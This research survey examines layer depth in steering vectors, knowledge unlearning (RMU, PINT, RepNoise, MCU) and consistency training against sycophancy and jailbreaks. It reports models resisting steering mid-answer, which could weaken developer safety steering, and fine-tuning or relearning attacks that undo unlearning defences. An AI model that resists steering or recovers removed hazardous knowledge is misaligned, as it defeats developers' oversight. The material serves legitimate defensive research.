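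When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They suggest this is why steering needs such large vectors. But the next layer cancelled some directions almost fully and reinforced others, so the same mechanism could weaken one steering vector and strengthen another. It also cannot be the only source of self-repair, because GPT-2 shows no such pattern between adjacent layers, yet Ahmad and colleagues found attention heads with negative slopes in GPT-2 too.

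When steering a model, a fixed response from later layers is easier to correct for than a backup that switches on. If later layers always remove 70% of a vector, an engineer can get the intended effect by making the vector about three times as long, provided the model still writes sensible text at that strength.

### Steering one layer or several

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) found that a steering vector's effect faded from layer to layer. They had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and, after each sentence, rate how happy or sad the story was on a scale from 0 to 10. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the activations, then used the weights of a happiness probe as a steering vector.

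Adding the vector at layer 8 alone did not change the ratings. Probes showed more happiness at that layer, but the difference disappeared within a few layers, which Bigelow and colleagues attribute to self-repair. When they steered every layer from 7 to 14, the shift lasted to the output.

The probe readings are weaker evidence for that explanation than they seem. Adding a positive multiple of a probe's weights to an activation always raises that probe's reading, so the shift at layer 8 was guaranteed. Probes at later layers have their own weights, which may point in other directions, so their readings can stay the same even if the added vector is still in the residual stream. Steering eight layers is also a stronger intervention overall than steering one.

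The choice of vector also mattered. Bigelow and colleagues also steered with a difference in means, the average activation on texts that show an emotion minus the average on contrasting texts. That vector worked at a single layer. The later layers were the same for both vectors, so they do not undo every edit made at that depth. The probe's weights may have been a direction that can be used to detect happiness but that later layers hardly use.

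*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) more systematically compares steering at one layer with steering at all layers. Heyman and Vandeputte trained steering vectors to make models follow formatting instructions that were missing from the prompt. They either applied the vector at the same strength to every token or used a small learned function to set the strength for each token from its activation. The table gives the percentage of instructions followed.

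| Model | No steering | Same strength, one layer | Same strength, all layers | Strength set per token, one layer | Strength set per token, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9 | 11.6 | 61.9 | 62.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6 | 10.7 | 36.9 | 54.9 | 68.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8 | 19.0 | 69.2 | 62.7 | 61.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 66.1 | 71.9 |

When the strength varied by token, steering a single layer was enough for the models to follow more than half of the instructions. In three of the four models, this worked better than steering all layers at equal strength. Much of the failure at one layer must therefore have come from how the vector was applied across tokens. This makes the two columns for equal strength weaker evidence than they seem that later layers undo an edit at one layer.

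The number of layers mattered more when Heyman and Vandeputte steered models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. When they set the steering strength separately for each token, steering at every layer instead of one raised the average trait score from 66.8 to 92.5 in Llama-3.2-3B, from 74.7 to 96.4 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 60.9 to 83.9 in Qwen2.5-7B, at equal coherence within each model.

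They also compared steered activations with those the model produces when a prompt asks for the trait. They measured error as the distance between the two, divided by the size of the change the prompt makes, so an unsteered run scores 1. Steering at one layer raised the error above 1 at that layer, meaning the activations were further from the prompted ones than they would have been without steering. Later layers then brought the error below 1. Some of what later layers remove may thus be an unwanted side effect of the edit.

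Steering all layers can also work less well than steering one. *First-Order Steering* (2026) converts changes in a model's weights into steering vectors. Applying these vectors at all layers, rather than at one, lowered average adherence to the target behaviours from 42.5% to 35.4% in a Mistral model, but raised it from 64.7% to 81.2% in a Qwen model and from 32.0% to 34.3% in a Gemma model.

### Resistance over the course of an answer

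A model can also recover from steering while it writes, by reacting to its own text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic, such as body positions, at every token of the answer. The steering vectors came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The team set each vector's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

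When steered, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off, wrote a phrase such as "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. It did this in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and in 3.8% of all answers the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models each improved their answers this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers.

This differs from the Hydra effect, in which later layers respond within a single forward pass. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the off-topic text alone could trigger a restart by giving the beginnings of such answers to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In a matched comparison with steering on, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. The text alone can therefore trigger a restart,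 and steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

The preceding text explains less of what happens after a restart. On a separate relevance score, steered text got 8.7 when it started from nothing, 30.4 when it followed an on-topic passage of matched length, and 54.5 when it followed the model's own corrections. The difference between the last two scores may come from internal resistance to the vector, or the corrections may remind the model of the question better than an ordinary on-topic passage does.

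Some evidence suggests that particular internal features are involved in these restarts. When McKenzie and colleagues switched off 26 features associated with going off topic or correcting it, the rate of successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. When they switched off random features with similar activity, the rate was 4.2%, within the margin of error of the original 3.8%.

The researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80 because resistance was clearer there, although the autoencoder had been trained on layer 50. They hypothesize that an earlier edit leaves more computation to process and correct the disturbance. They acknowledge that choosing the layer after seeing favourable results could introduce bias. For Gemma-2-27B, they similarly chose whichever of two layers showed more resistance.

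Part of the difference between models could also come from the depth at which they were steered. Three of the four smaller models were steered at about 60% of their depth, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B. However, Gemma-2-27B, steered at 48%, still stayed below 1%. Testing the hypothesis properly would require steering one model at many layers, adjusting the strength at each so that first attempts were equally poor, and comparing the restart rates.

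McKenzie and colleagues point out that this kind of resistance could protect a model against someone who tampers with its activations, but could also weaken steering that a developer adds for safety.

### Trained vectors that work at almost any layer

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained steering vectors to improve a model's mathematics and found no tendency for vectors near the input to work worse than vectors near the output. Such a tendency would be expected if later layers usually removed what an earlier one added. The researchers froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, and trained a single vector at one layer using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, then repeated this for every layer.

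The model's average score on six sets of mathematics problems was 14.3 before training. A vector at any one of 25 layers raised it to between 35.1 and 40.1, with 36.4 at layer 3 and 36.6 at layer 20. Vectors at the three other layers raised it less, to about 21 at layers 23 and 24 and to 29.4 at the last layer. Vectors at all layers raised it to 42.9, and fine-tuning all the weights raised it to 43.8.

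Sinii and colleagues tested whether a steering vector added at an early layer turns into the later layer's own vector as it passes through the network. They ran the model with and without the early vector and measured the difference in activations at each later layer. That difference was nearly orthogonal to the vector they had trained at the later layer. By the end of the network, however, the average shifts produced by vectors from all layers except the last pointed in similar directions, with cosines of at least 0.75.

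A steering vector can have a lasting effect even when its shift doesn't match the direction that steering at a later layer would use. Training is probably part of the reason. The gradient reaches an early vector through all the frozen layers after it, so training can find a direction that those layers turn into better answers. An engineer who takes a vector from a probe or from average activations can't be sure that later layers will use it this way.

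Steering vectors with similar scores can also work by different mechanisms. The last-layer vector mostly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt without steering gave about three-quarters of the vector's improvement.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested how long an added vector has to remain for steering to work. They steered models towards simple language tasks, such as translating English words into Spanish, by adding a vector at one layer, and then subtracted the same vector at a later one. The effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network. Early subtraction eliminated it, which suggests that the intervening layers had not quickly turned the vector into a separate representation of the task. If later layers had themselves removed the vector that early,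 they would have removed its effect too.

The vectors also had to be very large. In the two cases Shih and colleagues examined most closely, they were 77 and 26 times as long as the change that good examples in the prompt normally produced at that layer. When shortened to the normal length, they had less than 2% of the effect of copying activations from a correct prompt into all remaining layers.

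A much smaller edit worked when later layers were known to use the edited value. Shih and colleagues trained a model to write down the state of a puzzle after each move, then changed one hidden part of that state at layer 12. In two versions of the puzzle, the model computed the next state from the edited value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

### Image tokens that later layers no longer read

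An edit can also fail because it is made in too late a layer. LLaVA-Next is a language model that receives an image as a series of extra tokens. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) steered it by adding vectors at those tokens, for example to make it describe a picture of hay bales as if it showed pizza. Steering worked better in earlier layers.

To find out why, Rajaram and colleagues set the residual stream at every image token to zero, one layer at a time. This ruined the model's descriptions in early layers but had a negligible effect on their coherence after layer 12. They conclude that attention has moved the image information into the text tokens by then. A vector added to the image tokens at layer 20 could therefore remain unchanged in later layers and still have almost no effect on the answer.

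Coherence is a weak test of this, because a model that had lost the image information might still describe the wrong thing fluently. Scoring the descriptions for accuracy would be better. Still, the result shows why an edit can have a stronger effect when more layers follow it. An early edit changes the image tokens while later layers still read them. Under McKenzie and colleagues' hypothesis, by contrast, editing early mainly gives the model more chances to correct the disturbance.

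### Separating correction, dilution and disuse

A third possible reason for fading is dilution. The residual stream tends to grow longer as layers add to it, while the steering vector keeps its length. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that in a model with 2 billion parameters, the stream's length rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24. A vector of length 15 would be 20% as long as the stream at layer 22 but only 8% as long at layer 24. Because transformer layers rescale their input before using it, the vector would have less influence on the later layer.

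Dilution alone cannot explain why an early edit would fail where a late edit of the same length works, because both vectors are equally small relative to the stream at the output. Rescaling also seems to matter little for self-repair after ablation. Removing a component can shorten the stream, so that rescaling strengthens everything else, but Ahmad and colleagues found that this effect explained at most 4.5% of the response they examined.

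To separate the three explanations, a researcher could run the model twice on the same text, with and without steering, and measure how much of the added vector $v$ remains at each later layer:

$$p_\ell = \frac{(\tilde h_\ell - h_\ell)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

Here $\tilde h_\ell$ is the activation with steering and $h_\ell$ the activation without it. Immediately after the edit, $p_\ell = 1$. The value of $p_\ell$ falls to 0.3 if a later layer adds $-0.7v$ in response.

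| Explanation | Remaining share $p_\ell$ | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers correct the edit | Falls towards 0 | Holding the opposing components at their unsteered outputs strengthens the effect |
| The growing stream dilutes it | Stays near 1 | Lengthening the vector in proportion to the stream restores the effect |
| Later layers do not read it | Stays near 1 | Removing the vector after that layer changes nothing |

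A fall in $p_\ell$ does not by itself prove correction, because later layers may have turned the vector into something else with the same effect. The researcher also has to check the output while preventing individual components from responding. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies this kind of test to ablation. It measures the model's performance after ablating a set of attention heads, then repeats the ablation with one later head frozen. If performance is 2.0 when that head can respond and 1.2 when it cannot, the head's response added 0.8.

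The same test would work for the happiness vector that faded in Llama-3.1-8B. If $p_\ell$ stayed near 1 after layer 8, the later layers had not removed the vector, and the later probes were measuring other directions. If $p_\ell$ fell, freezing the components whose outputs opposed the vector would show whether their response kept the ratings from changing.

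## Removing knowledge from language models at different depths

Steering does not change a model's weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without the added vector. *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains the weights to shift activations in a similar way, but only for texts on a hazardous topic. RMU computes its loss at one layer and updates only that layer and the two before it.

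### The RMU loss

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_F}\lVert h_\ell(x_F;\theta) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_R}\lVert h_\ell(x_R;\theta) - h_\ell(x_R;\theta_{\text{ref}})\rVert^2$$

Here $x_F$ is a text to forget, such as a paper on dangerous viruses, and $x_R$ is a text to retain, such as a Wikipedia article. The target is $cu$, where $u$ is a random unit vector fixed throughout training and $c$ sets the target's length. The forget loss pulls the activations on every forget text towards $cu$, and the retain loss keeps the activations on retain texts close to their original values.

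If $u = (1, 0)$ and $c = 6.5$, the target is $(6.5, 0)$. A forget text with activation $(3, 4)$ contributes $3.5^2 + 4^2 = 28.25$ to the loss.

Dang and colleagues applied 500 updates to Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, with the loss applied at layer 7. Accuracy on four-option questions about hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 28.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%.

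### What the untouched layers do

Layers 8 to 31 of this model still compute the same function $f$, but on a forget text they receive a vector close to $cu$ at every token position.

To work out the consequence, Dang and colleagues write the new activation as $cu + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small random error with variance $\eta$ in every direction. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at $cu$, the scores for the next token are approximately

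$$f(cu) + J\varepsilon$$

These scores follow a normal distribution with mean $f(cu)$ and covariance $\eta JJ^\top$. The mean is the same for every forget text, so two different questions about viruses get nearly the same scores. Dang and colleagues expected this to make the model less confident. On 3,260 hazardous questions, the highest token score did tend to be lower after unlearning.

The derivation assumes that $\varepsilon$ is pure noise. If $\varepsilon$ still contains information about the text, later layers may be able to use it, as they can after linear erasure. RMU makes this harder because it is meant to remove every difference between forget texts, including nonlinear ones.

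The same reasoning may explain why RMU withstands some attacks that use the model's gradients to search for a harmful prompt. If the activation is close to $cu$ whatever the prompt, changing the prompt barely changes the output, so the gradient gives the attacker little guidance. This argument doesn't apply to attacks that work without gradients.

The original layers also keep their old response to meaningful directions. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the random target with vectors that represent concepts. The unlearned models then behaved in ways that matched those concepts, including changes in refusal, sentiment and language. We would expect this if $f$ stays the same and its input moves to a point that already had a meaning.

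RMU updates only three layers, so restoring their original weights would bring back the original model exactly. RMU therefore blocks access to knowledge that may remain in the weights of later layers.

### Moving the target layer

Dang and colleagues repeated the Zephyr experiment with every target layer from 3 to 31, keeping $c$ at 6.5. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed at layers 11 to 31.

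The paper attributes this to the length of the activations, which grows with depth. In the early layers, activations on forget texts started out shorter than the target length of 6.5 and grew towards it during training. From layer 11 onward, they started out longer than 6.5 and stayed the same length throughout training, and the forget loss did not converge.

The failure may occur because the residual stream at layer 20 contains the summed contributions of all earlier layers. To reach a short target, the three trainable layers would have to cancel most of that sum, while the retain loss, with a weight of 1,200, discourages large changes. Length alone does not fully explain the failure, because squared distance has a gradient whether an activation is too long or too short.

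In another test, Dang and colleagues added a fixed noise vector to the average forget activation and measured the relative change in later layers. The change shrank with depth, which they take to mean that unlearning at later layers needs larger disturbances. Part of the decrease is probably due to dilution, as with steering vectors.

Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed $c$ with

$$\beta\,\lVert h_\ell(x_F;\theta_{\text{ref}})\rVert$$

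With $\beta = 5$, the target is five times as long as the original activation, whichever layer the developer chooses. An activation of length 4 gets a target of length 20, and one of length 40 gets a target of length 200.

Compared with ordinary RMU, this lowered average accuracy on the biology questions by a further 13.1% at layers 3 to 10 and 15.6% at layers 11 to 31. The fixed target was already long enough at layers 3 to 10, so a longer target seems to help at any depth. Much of the original depth effect therefore came from using one coefficient for layers with very different scales.

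Some of the effect remained. The table gives biology accuracy after Adaptive RMU in three other models, at every fourth target layer.

| Target layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.8 | 71.2 | 67.3 |
| 3 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| 7 | 26.1 | 29.3 | 26.3 |
| 11 | 27.4 | 64.9 | 27.6 |
| 15 | 27.2 | 44.4 | 25.4 |
| 19 | 27.1 | 41.1 | 38.4 |
| 23 | 50.4 | 54.6 | 52.4 |
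| 27 | 39.0 | 70.0 | 63.2 |
| 31 | 64.8 | 70.4 | 66.0 |

In Yi and Mistral, unlearning now works even when the loss is applied well into the middle of the network. Llama-3's results are erratic, with accuracy at 60.8% when the loss is at layer 20 and 33.7% when it is at layer 21. In all three models, a loss at the last layer produces almost no unlearning.

Repair by later layers cannot explain that last result, because no layers follow layer 31. MMLU accuracy also stayed within about half a point of its original value in each model, so training had probably changed very little. The larger scale of late activations may still be the reason. A target five times as long as the activation is much further away at a late layer than at an early one, but every run had 500 steps, and the optimiser, AdamW, takes steps of roughly the same size however large the loss is. A fairer comparison would train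 at each layer until the forget loss had fallen by the same proportion.

The texts used for the retain loss can matter more than the layer. When Dang and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia articles with harmless biology and cybersecurity texts, Adaptive RMU failed at almost every layer of Zephyr. Applying the loss at layer 6 or layer 10 did bring biology accuracy below 30%, but it also cut MMLU accuracy to about 30%. The harmless texts share a lot of vocabulary with the texts to be forgotten, so it is hard to move the representations of the latter to a single point while holding those of the harmless texts in place.

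### Evidence for middle layers

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, compared target layers using gradients. For an unlearning loss $L_u$ and the model's prediction loss $R$ on some data, they compute

$$e = \nabla_\theta R \cdot \nabla_\theta L_u$$

A small training step on $L_u$ changes $R$ by approximately $-e$ times the learning rate. The step should make the model worse at predicting the forget data, so $e$ should be negative on that data and zero or positive on all other data.

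They computed this for RMU in a Llama-2-7B model that had learned facts about fictitious authors. Of three target layers, which they number 11, 22 and 33, layer 22 looked best. For their final comparison of unlearning methods, they used layer 21 with $c = 2$ in Llama-2-7B, and layer 9 with $c = 4$ in the smaller Phi-1.5.

This conflicts less with the sweep on Zephyr than it appears to, because Wang and colleagues tried only three depths, and their model had learned the facts recently through fine-tuning, whereas Zephyr's knowledge of biology came mostly from pretraining. They also found that RMU is very sensitive to $c$ and that a bad choice can even work against unlearning. A sweep over layers with one coefficient therefore partly measures which layer suits that coefficient.

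Their measure describes the effect of only one small step, and they caution that it neglects some properties of the model and that prediction loss can be a misleading measure of knowledge. At every layer they tried, the damage to performance on other data was about as large as the forgetting.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, choose which layers to update before unlearning begins. They add noise to a prompt so that the model fails to answer, then restore the clean activations of one component at a time. If restoring a layer's MLP brings back much of the correct answer's probability, they treat that MLP as important for storing the knowledge. They then update only the MLP weights in a window of such layers and compute the loss at the window's last layer.

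KUDA also protects other knowledge more directly than a retain loss does, by removing from each weight change $\Delta W$ most of the component that would alter a layer's output on retained texts. If $x\,\Delta W = 0$ for an input $x$, then $x(W + \Delta W) = xW$, so the layer's output on that input stays the same. Fang and colleagues relax this condition because the texts to forget overlap with the texts to retain. They report a 1.7% loss of general ability on the hazardous-knowledge benchmark.

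### Noise at every layer

In 2024, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, in *Representation Noising*, tried to make a model with public weights hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes. Their method, RepNoise, minimises

$$L_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, L_{\text{harmful}}$$

The first term is the prediction loss on harmless texts, and the last is the prediction loss on harmful texts. The last term is subtracted, so training makes the model worse at predicting harmful text. The noise loss compares activations on harmful texts with Gaussian noise at every layer.

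The noise loss is included because a model can become worse at predicting harmful text while its earlier layers keep most of their information about it. When Rosati and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat without the noise loss, the weights changed mostly in the last layers, which fine-tuning tends to alter more than earlier ones. The logit lens also showed harmful text becoming less likely mainly near the end of the network. With the noise loss, both changes were spread more evenly across the layers.

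They then simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful questions and answers. A classifier rated the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. After an attack with 10,000 examples, the score was 0.74 for the undefended model, 0.70 for RepNoise without its noise loss, and 0.12 for the full RepNoise defence.

To test whether depth mattered, they repeated the defence with some weights frozen. The attacks in the table used 1,000 or 10,000 examples. The last column shows results with the attacker's learning rate doubled.

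| Weights frozen during the defence | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 1,000 examples, doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Output matrix | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The defence needed to change the early layers. With layers 0 to 10 frozen, the weakest attack produced a higher harm score than on the undefended model. When layers 10 to 20 were frozen, the defence worked only against the weakest attack.

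These runs vary which weights can change but compute the loss at the same layers, so they do not show that a noise loss on the early layers alone would be enough. When layers 20 to 31 are frozen, the noise losses at those layers still train the earlier layers. But when layers 0 to 10 are frozen, the noise losses there train almost nothing, because the activations at those layers can change only if the token embeddings do. The harmful information in the early layers therefore remains, and an attacker who fine-tunes the whole model can build on it.

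One row doesn't fit a simple account of depth. Freezing only the last layer let the attack with 10,000 examples succeed, with a score of 0.67, yet freezing layers 20 to 31, which include the last layer, gave 0.13. Rosati and colleagues report that RepNoise is sensitive to its training settings, so differences between single runs may explain the discrepancy. The differences between 0.08, 0.10 and 0.13 in the first column don't support strong conclusions.

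Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that higher learning rates and more data can defeat the defence. It also failed when the attacker's harmful questions came from a different dataset, and it needs paired safe and unsafe answers, which are expensive to collect. They tested it only against supervised fine-tuning attacks. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared defences applied before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence from one phase rarely worked against attacks from another.

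### Forgetting without collapse

RMU and RepNoise both try to make activations on unwanted texts uninformative. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, argue that RMU goes further than forgetting requires. For $m$ activations $z_j$ with average $\bar z$, its forget loss splits into two parts, apart from a constant factor:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \lVert z_j - cu\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar z - cu\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \lVert z_j - \bar z\rVert^2$$

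The last part is zero only when all activations are identical. Suppose a model should forget that a man's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. If RMU succeeds completely, the later layers receive the same activations for both parents and must give the same answer about each.

Their method, PINT, requires only that an activation carry no information about the next token in the text to be forgotten. It measures this with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

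$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{m^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

Each entry $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between activations $i$ and $j$, and $L_{ij}$ is 1 if the same token follows both and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the matrix $H$ subtracts averages. HSIC is large when similar activations tend to come before the same token.

Suppose four activations have the values 1, 1, –1 and –1, and two activations count as similar only if they are equal. If the next tokens are "florist", "florist", "developer" and "developer", the token can be determined from the activation and HSIC is 0.25. If they are "florist", "developer", "florist" and "developer", HSIC is 0. The activations still differ from one another, so the last part of the RMU loss remains 1.

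PINT applies this loss at the final layer, together with a retain loss like RMU's. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that HSIC limits how much better than guessing the model can reproduce the forgotten text:

$$\mathrm{EM} - \mathrm{EM}_\perp \le C_\theta\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}$$

EM is the share of tokens to be forgotten that the model predicts correctly, and $\mathrm{EM}_\perp$ is the share it would predict correctly if the true tokens were unrelated to its predictions. The factor $C_\theta$ depends on the model and grows when similar activations lead to different predictions. Lowering HSIC therefore guarantees less memorisation only if $C_\theta$ does not grow enough to cancel the reduction. In the reported experiments, $C_\theta$ never grew that much.

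An experiment with 1,024 fictitious people tested the argument about collapse. A model was trained on each person's occupation and university major. The goal was then to remove its knowledge of the occupations of 256 people while keeping its knowledge of their majors. RMU and PINT both reduced accuracy on the occupations to near the guessing rate of 12.5%. Accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19% with RMU, but only to 97% with PINT.

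Shkabrii and colleagues tuned RMU over layers and other settings, so a poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But PINT and RMU differ in depth as well as in the requirement to collapse. PINT can use the entire network to distinguish a question about someone's job from one about their degree, whereas RMU at an intermediate layer has to distinguish them by that layer. Applying both losses at the same depth, with the same trainable weights, would separate the effect of depth from that of the collapse requirement.

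PINT also worked on a larger model, Llama-3-70B, where it lowered accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6% while MMLU accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

### Which layers still hold the knowledge

A loss at the final layer sends a gradient through the whole network but does not require the earlier layers to forget. Shkabrii and colleagues therefore trained linear probes at every layer to predict the next token. Even at the most revealing layer, the probe recovered fewer forgotten tokens after PINT than after any other method. As with linear erasure, the activations could still hold information in a form that linear probes miss.

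Another way to test a layer of an unlearned model is to check whether the original model can still use that layer's activations. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) do this with three models: the original, the unlearned model, and one never trained on the facts to be unlearned. They copy activations from the third model into the original, one layer at a time, and record how far the log-probability of the correct answer drops. They then repeat this with activations from the unlearned model.

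Suppose the drops at layer 10 are 2.0 with the model that never learned the fact and 0.5 with the unlearned model. Unlearning has erased 0.5/2.0, or 25%, of what that layer contributes. If the drops at layer 20 are 4.0 and 3.0, the figure there is 75%. The unlearning depth score averages these figures, weighted by the drops from the first model:

$$\frac{2.0\times 0.25 + 4.0\times 0.75}{2.0+4.0} \approx 0.58$$

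A score of 0 means that the original model can fully recover the fact from the unlearned activations, and a score of 1 means that it can recover no more than from the activations of a model that never learned the fact.

Lee and colleagues tested the score on 30 models that had trained on the facts and 30 that had not. It separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.971, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The logit lens reached 0.927, and CKA reached only 0.648.

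By this measure, the choice of layer limits how deeply RMU can unlearn. When the loss is applied at layer 7, training updates only layers 5 to 7, so the activations up to layer 4 don't change. Copying them into the original model therefore has no effect, and the erased share at those layers is zero.

The score can still miss something because Lee and colleagues replace activations only at the positions that predict the answer. Attention in the original model can therefore fetch the fact from earlier tokens, which makes the drops smaller.

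### Directions that relearning restores

Two unlearning runs at the same layer can also change different directions in the activations, and some changes last longer than others. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used principal component analysis to find the few directions along which activations vary most. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning mainly changed these directions, and fine-tuning the model on some of the forgotten material often undid more than 90% of that change. Changes in directions with little variation lasted better.

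A simplified model of training gives the share of the change that relearning reverses:

$$1 - e^{-a\sigma^2 T}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the direction, $T$ is the number of relearning steps, and $a$ is a constant. If $a\sigma^2T = 3$ for a dominant direction, relearning reverses 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses about 3%.

Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the average direction and the most variable directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. To evaluate MCU, its developers fine-tuned each unlearned model on 80% of the forgotten facts, then tested the model on the other 20%. The table gives results for biology. CIR is an earlier method that filters dominant directions out of the gradients, and MLP Breaking is a loss that pushes MLP outputs to be orthogonal to their original values.

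| Method | Biology accuracy after unlearning | After relearning | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0 | 48.7 | 46.5 |
| RMU + CIR | 27.9 | 47.6 | 63.7 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 32.2 | 39.5 | 63.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

Adding MCU to plain RMU made almost no difference. It helped more when combined with CIR, although the RMU version with both had also forgotten less initially. For MLP Breaking, Xiao and colleagues controlled for this difference by comparing models that had forgotten about equally, and found that MCU lowered biology accuracy after relearning from 29.6% to 25.4%.

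The choice of directions seems to matter. Removing the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones gave an accuracy after relearning of 29.7% on biology, compared with 26.4% for MCU, and 37.6% on cybersecurity, compared with 31.6%.

The formula for recovery relies on a linear approximation of training. The experiments test relearning but not prompt-based attacks. Xiao and colleagues averaged change and recovery over all layers, so it is still unknown whether changes in the less variable directions last equally well at every depth.

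## Training a model to treat two prompts alike: one layer, all layers or the output

Consistency training takes its target from the model's own behaviour, whereas RMU pulls the activations on hazardous texts towards an arbitrary vector. A developer starts with a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and makes a wrapped prompt by adding something irrelevant, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The developer then trains the model to handle the wrapped prompt as it already handles the clean one.

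This training mainly targets sycophancy, where a model adopts a user's mistaken opinion, and jailbreaks, where role-play or other added text gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The model must already behave well on the clean prompt, because the training only extends that behaviour to more prompts.

### A loss on answers and a loss on activations

James Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in 2024. The model first answers the clean prompt. Training then raises the probability of the same answer, $y$, after the wrapped prompt:

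$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid x_{\text{wrapped}},\, y_{<t}\big)$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before it. The loss does not directly constrain any hidden layer.

Irpan and colleagues proposed activation consistency training (ACT), which compares the residual streams on the two prompts:

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \frac{1}{nL}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big\lVert h_{\ell,t}(x_{\text{wrapped}};\theta) - h_{\ell,t}(x_{\text{clean}};\theta_{\text{ref}})\big\rVert^2$$

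The sums run over all $L$ layers and over the $n$ tokens that the two prompts share at their ends. The clean activations come from the original weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ and stay fixed during training.

ACT has no second loss that rewards a new task, so if a developer applied it at layer 10 alone, the later layers would change only through weight decay. Drift in those layers therefore cannot explain why matching one layer might not be enough. The explanation has to involve routes that bypass the constraint, or mismatches that the later layers enlarge.

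### Patching one layer or all of them

Before training, Irpan and colleagues used activation patching to estimate how much perfectly matching the activations would help. They gave Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, MMLU questions with a wrong answer suggested in the prompt. While the model read each of these wrapped prompts, they replaced its activations with those from the clean prompt, which lacked the suggestion. They stopped patching when the answer began.

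| Activations replaced | Questions on which the model avoided sycophancy |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Layer 20 only | 65% |
| All layers | 86% |

Patching one layer gave 16 of the 37 percentage points that patching every layer gave. Irpan and colleagues' general explanation is that more patching leaves fewer paths from the misleading text to the answer. The architecture allows a more specific explanation, but the experiment did not test it.

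Suppose the patch at layer 20 covers every position in the prompt. Layers 21 to 26 then process the prompt exactly as in the clean run, so the misleading remark can affect the answer only after its first token. When the model processes that token, attention in layers 1 to 20 reads prompt vectors that still contain the remark, because the patch replaced none of the vectors entering those layers.

Patching all layers blocks most of this route. Attention in the first layer may still read the original token vectors, which could be one reason the score stopped at 86%. Irpan and colleagues attribute the remaining 14% to factual errors and to the model attending to the misleading text while it writes its answer.

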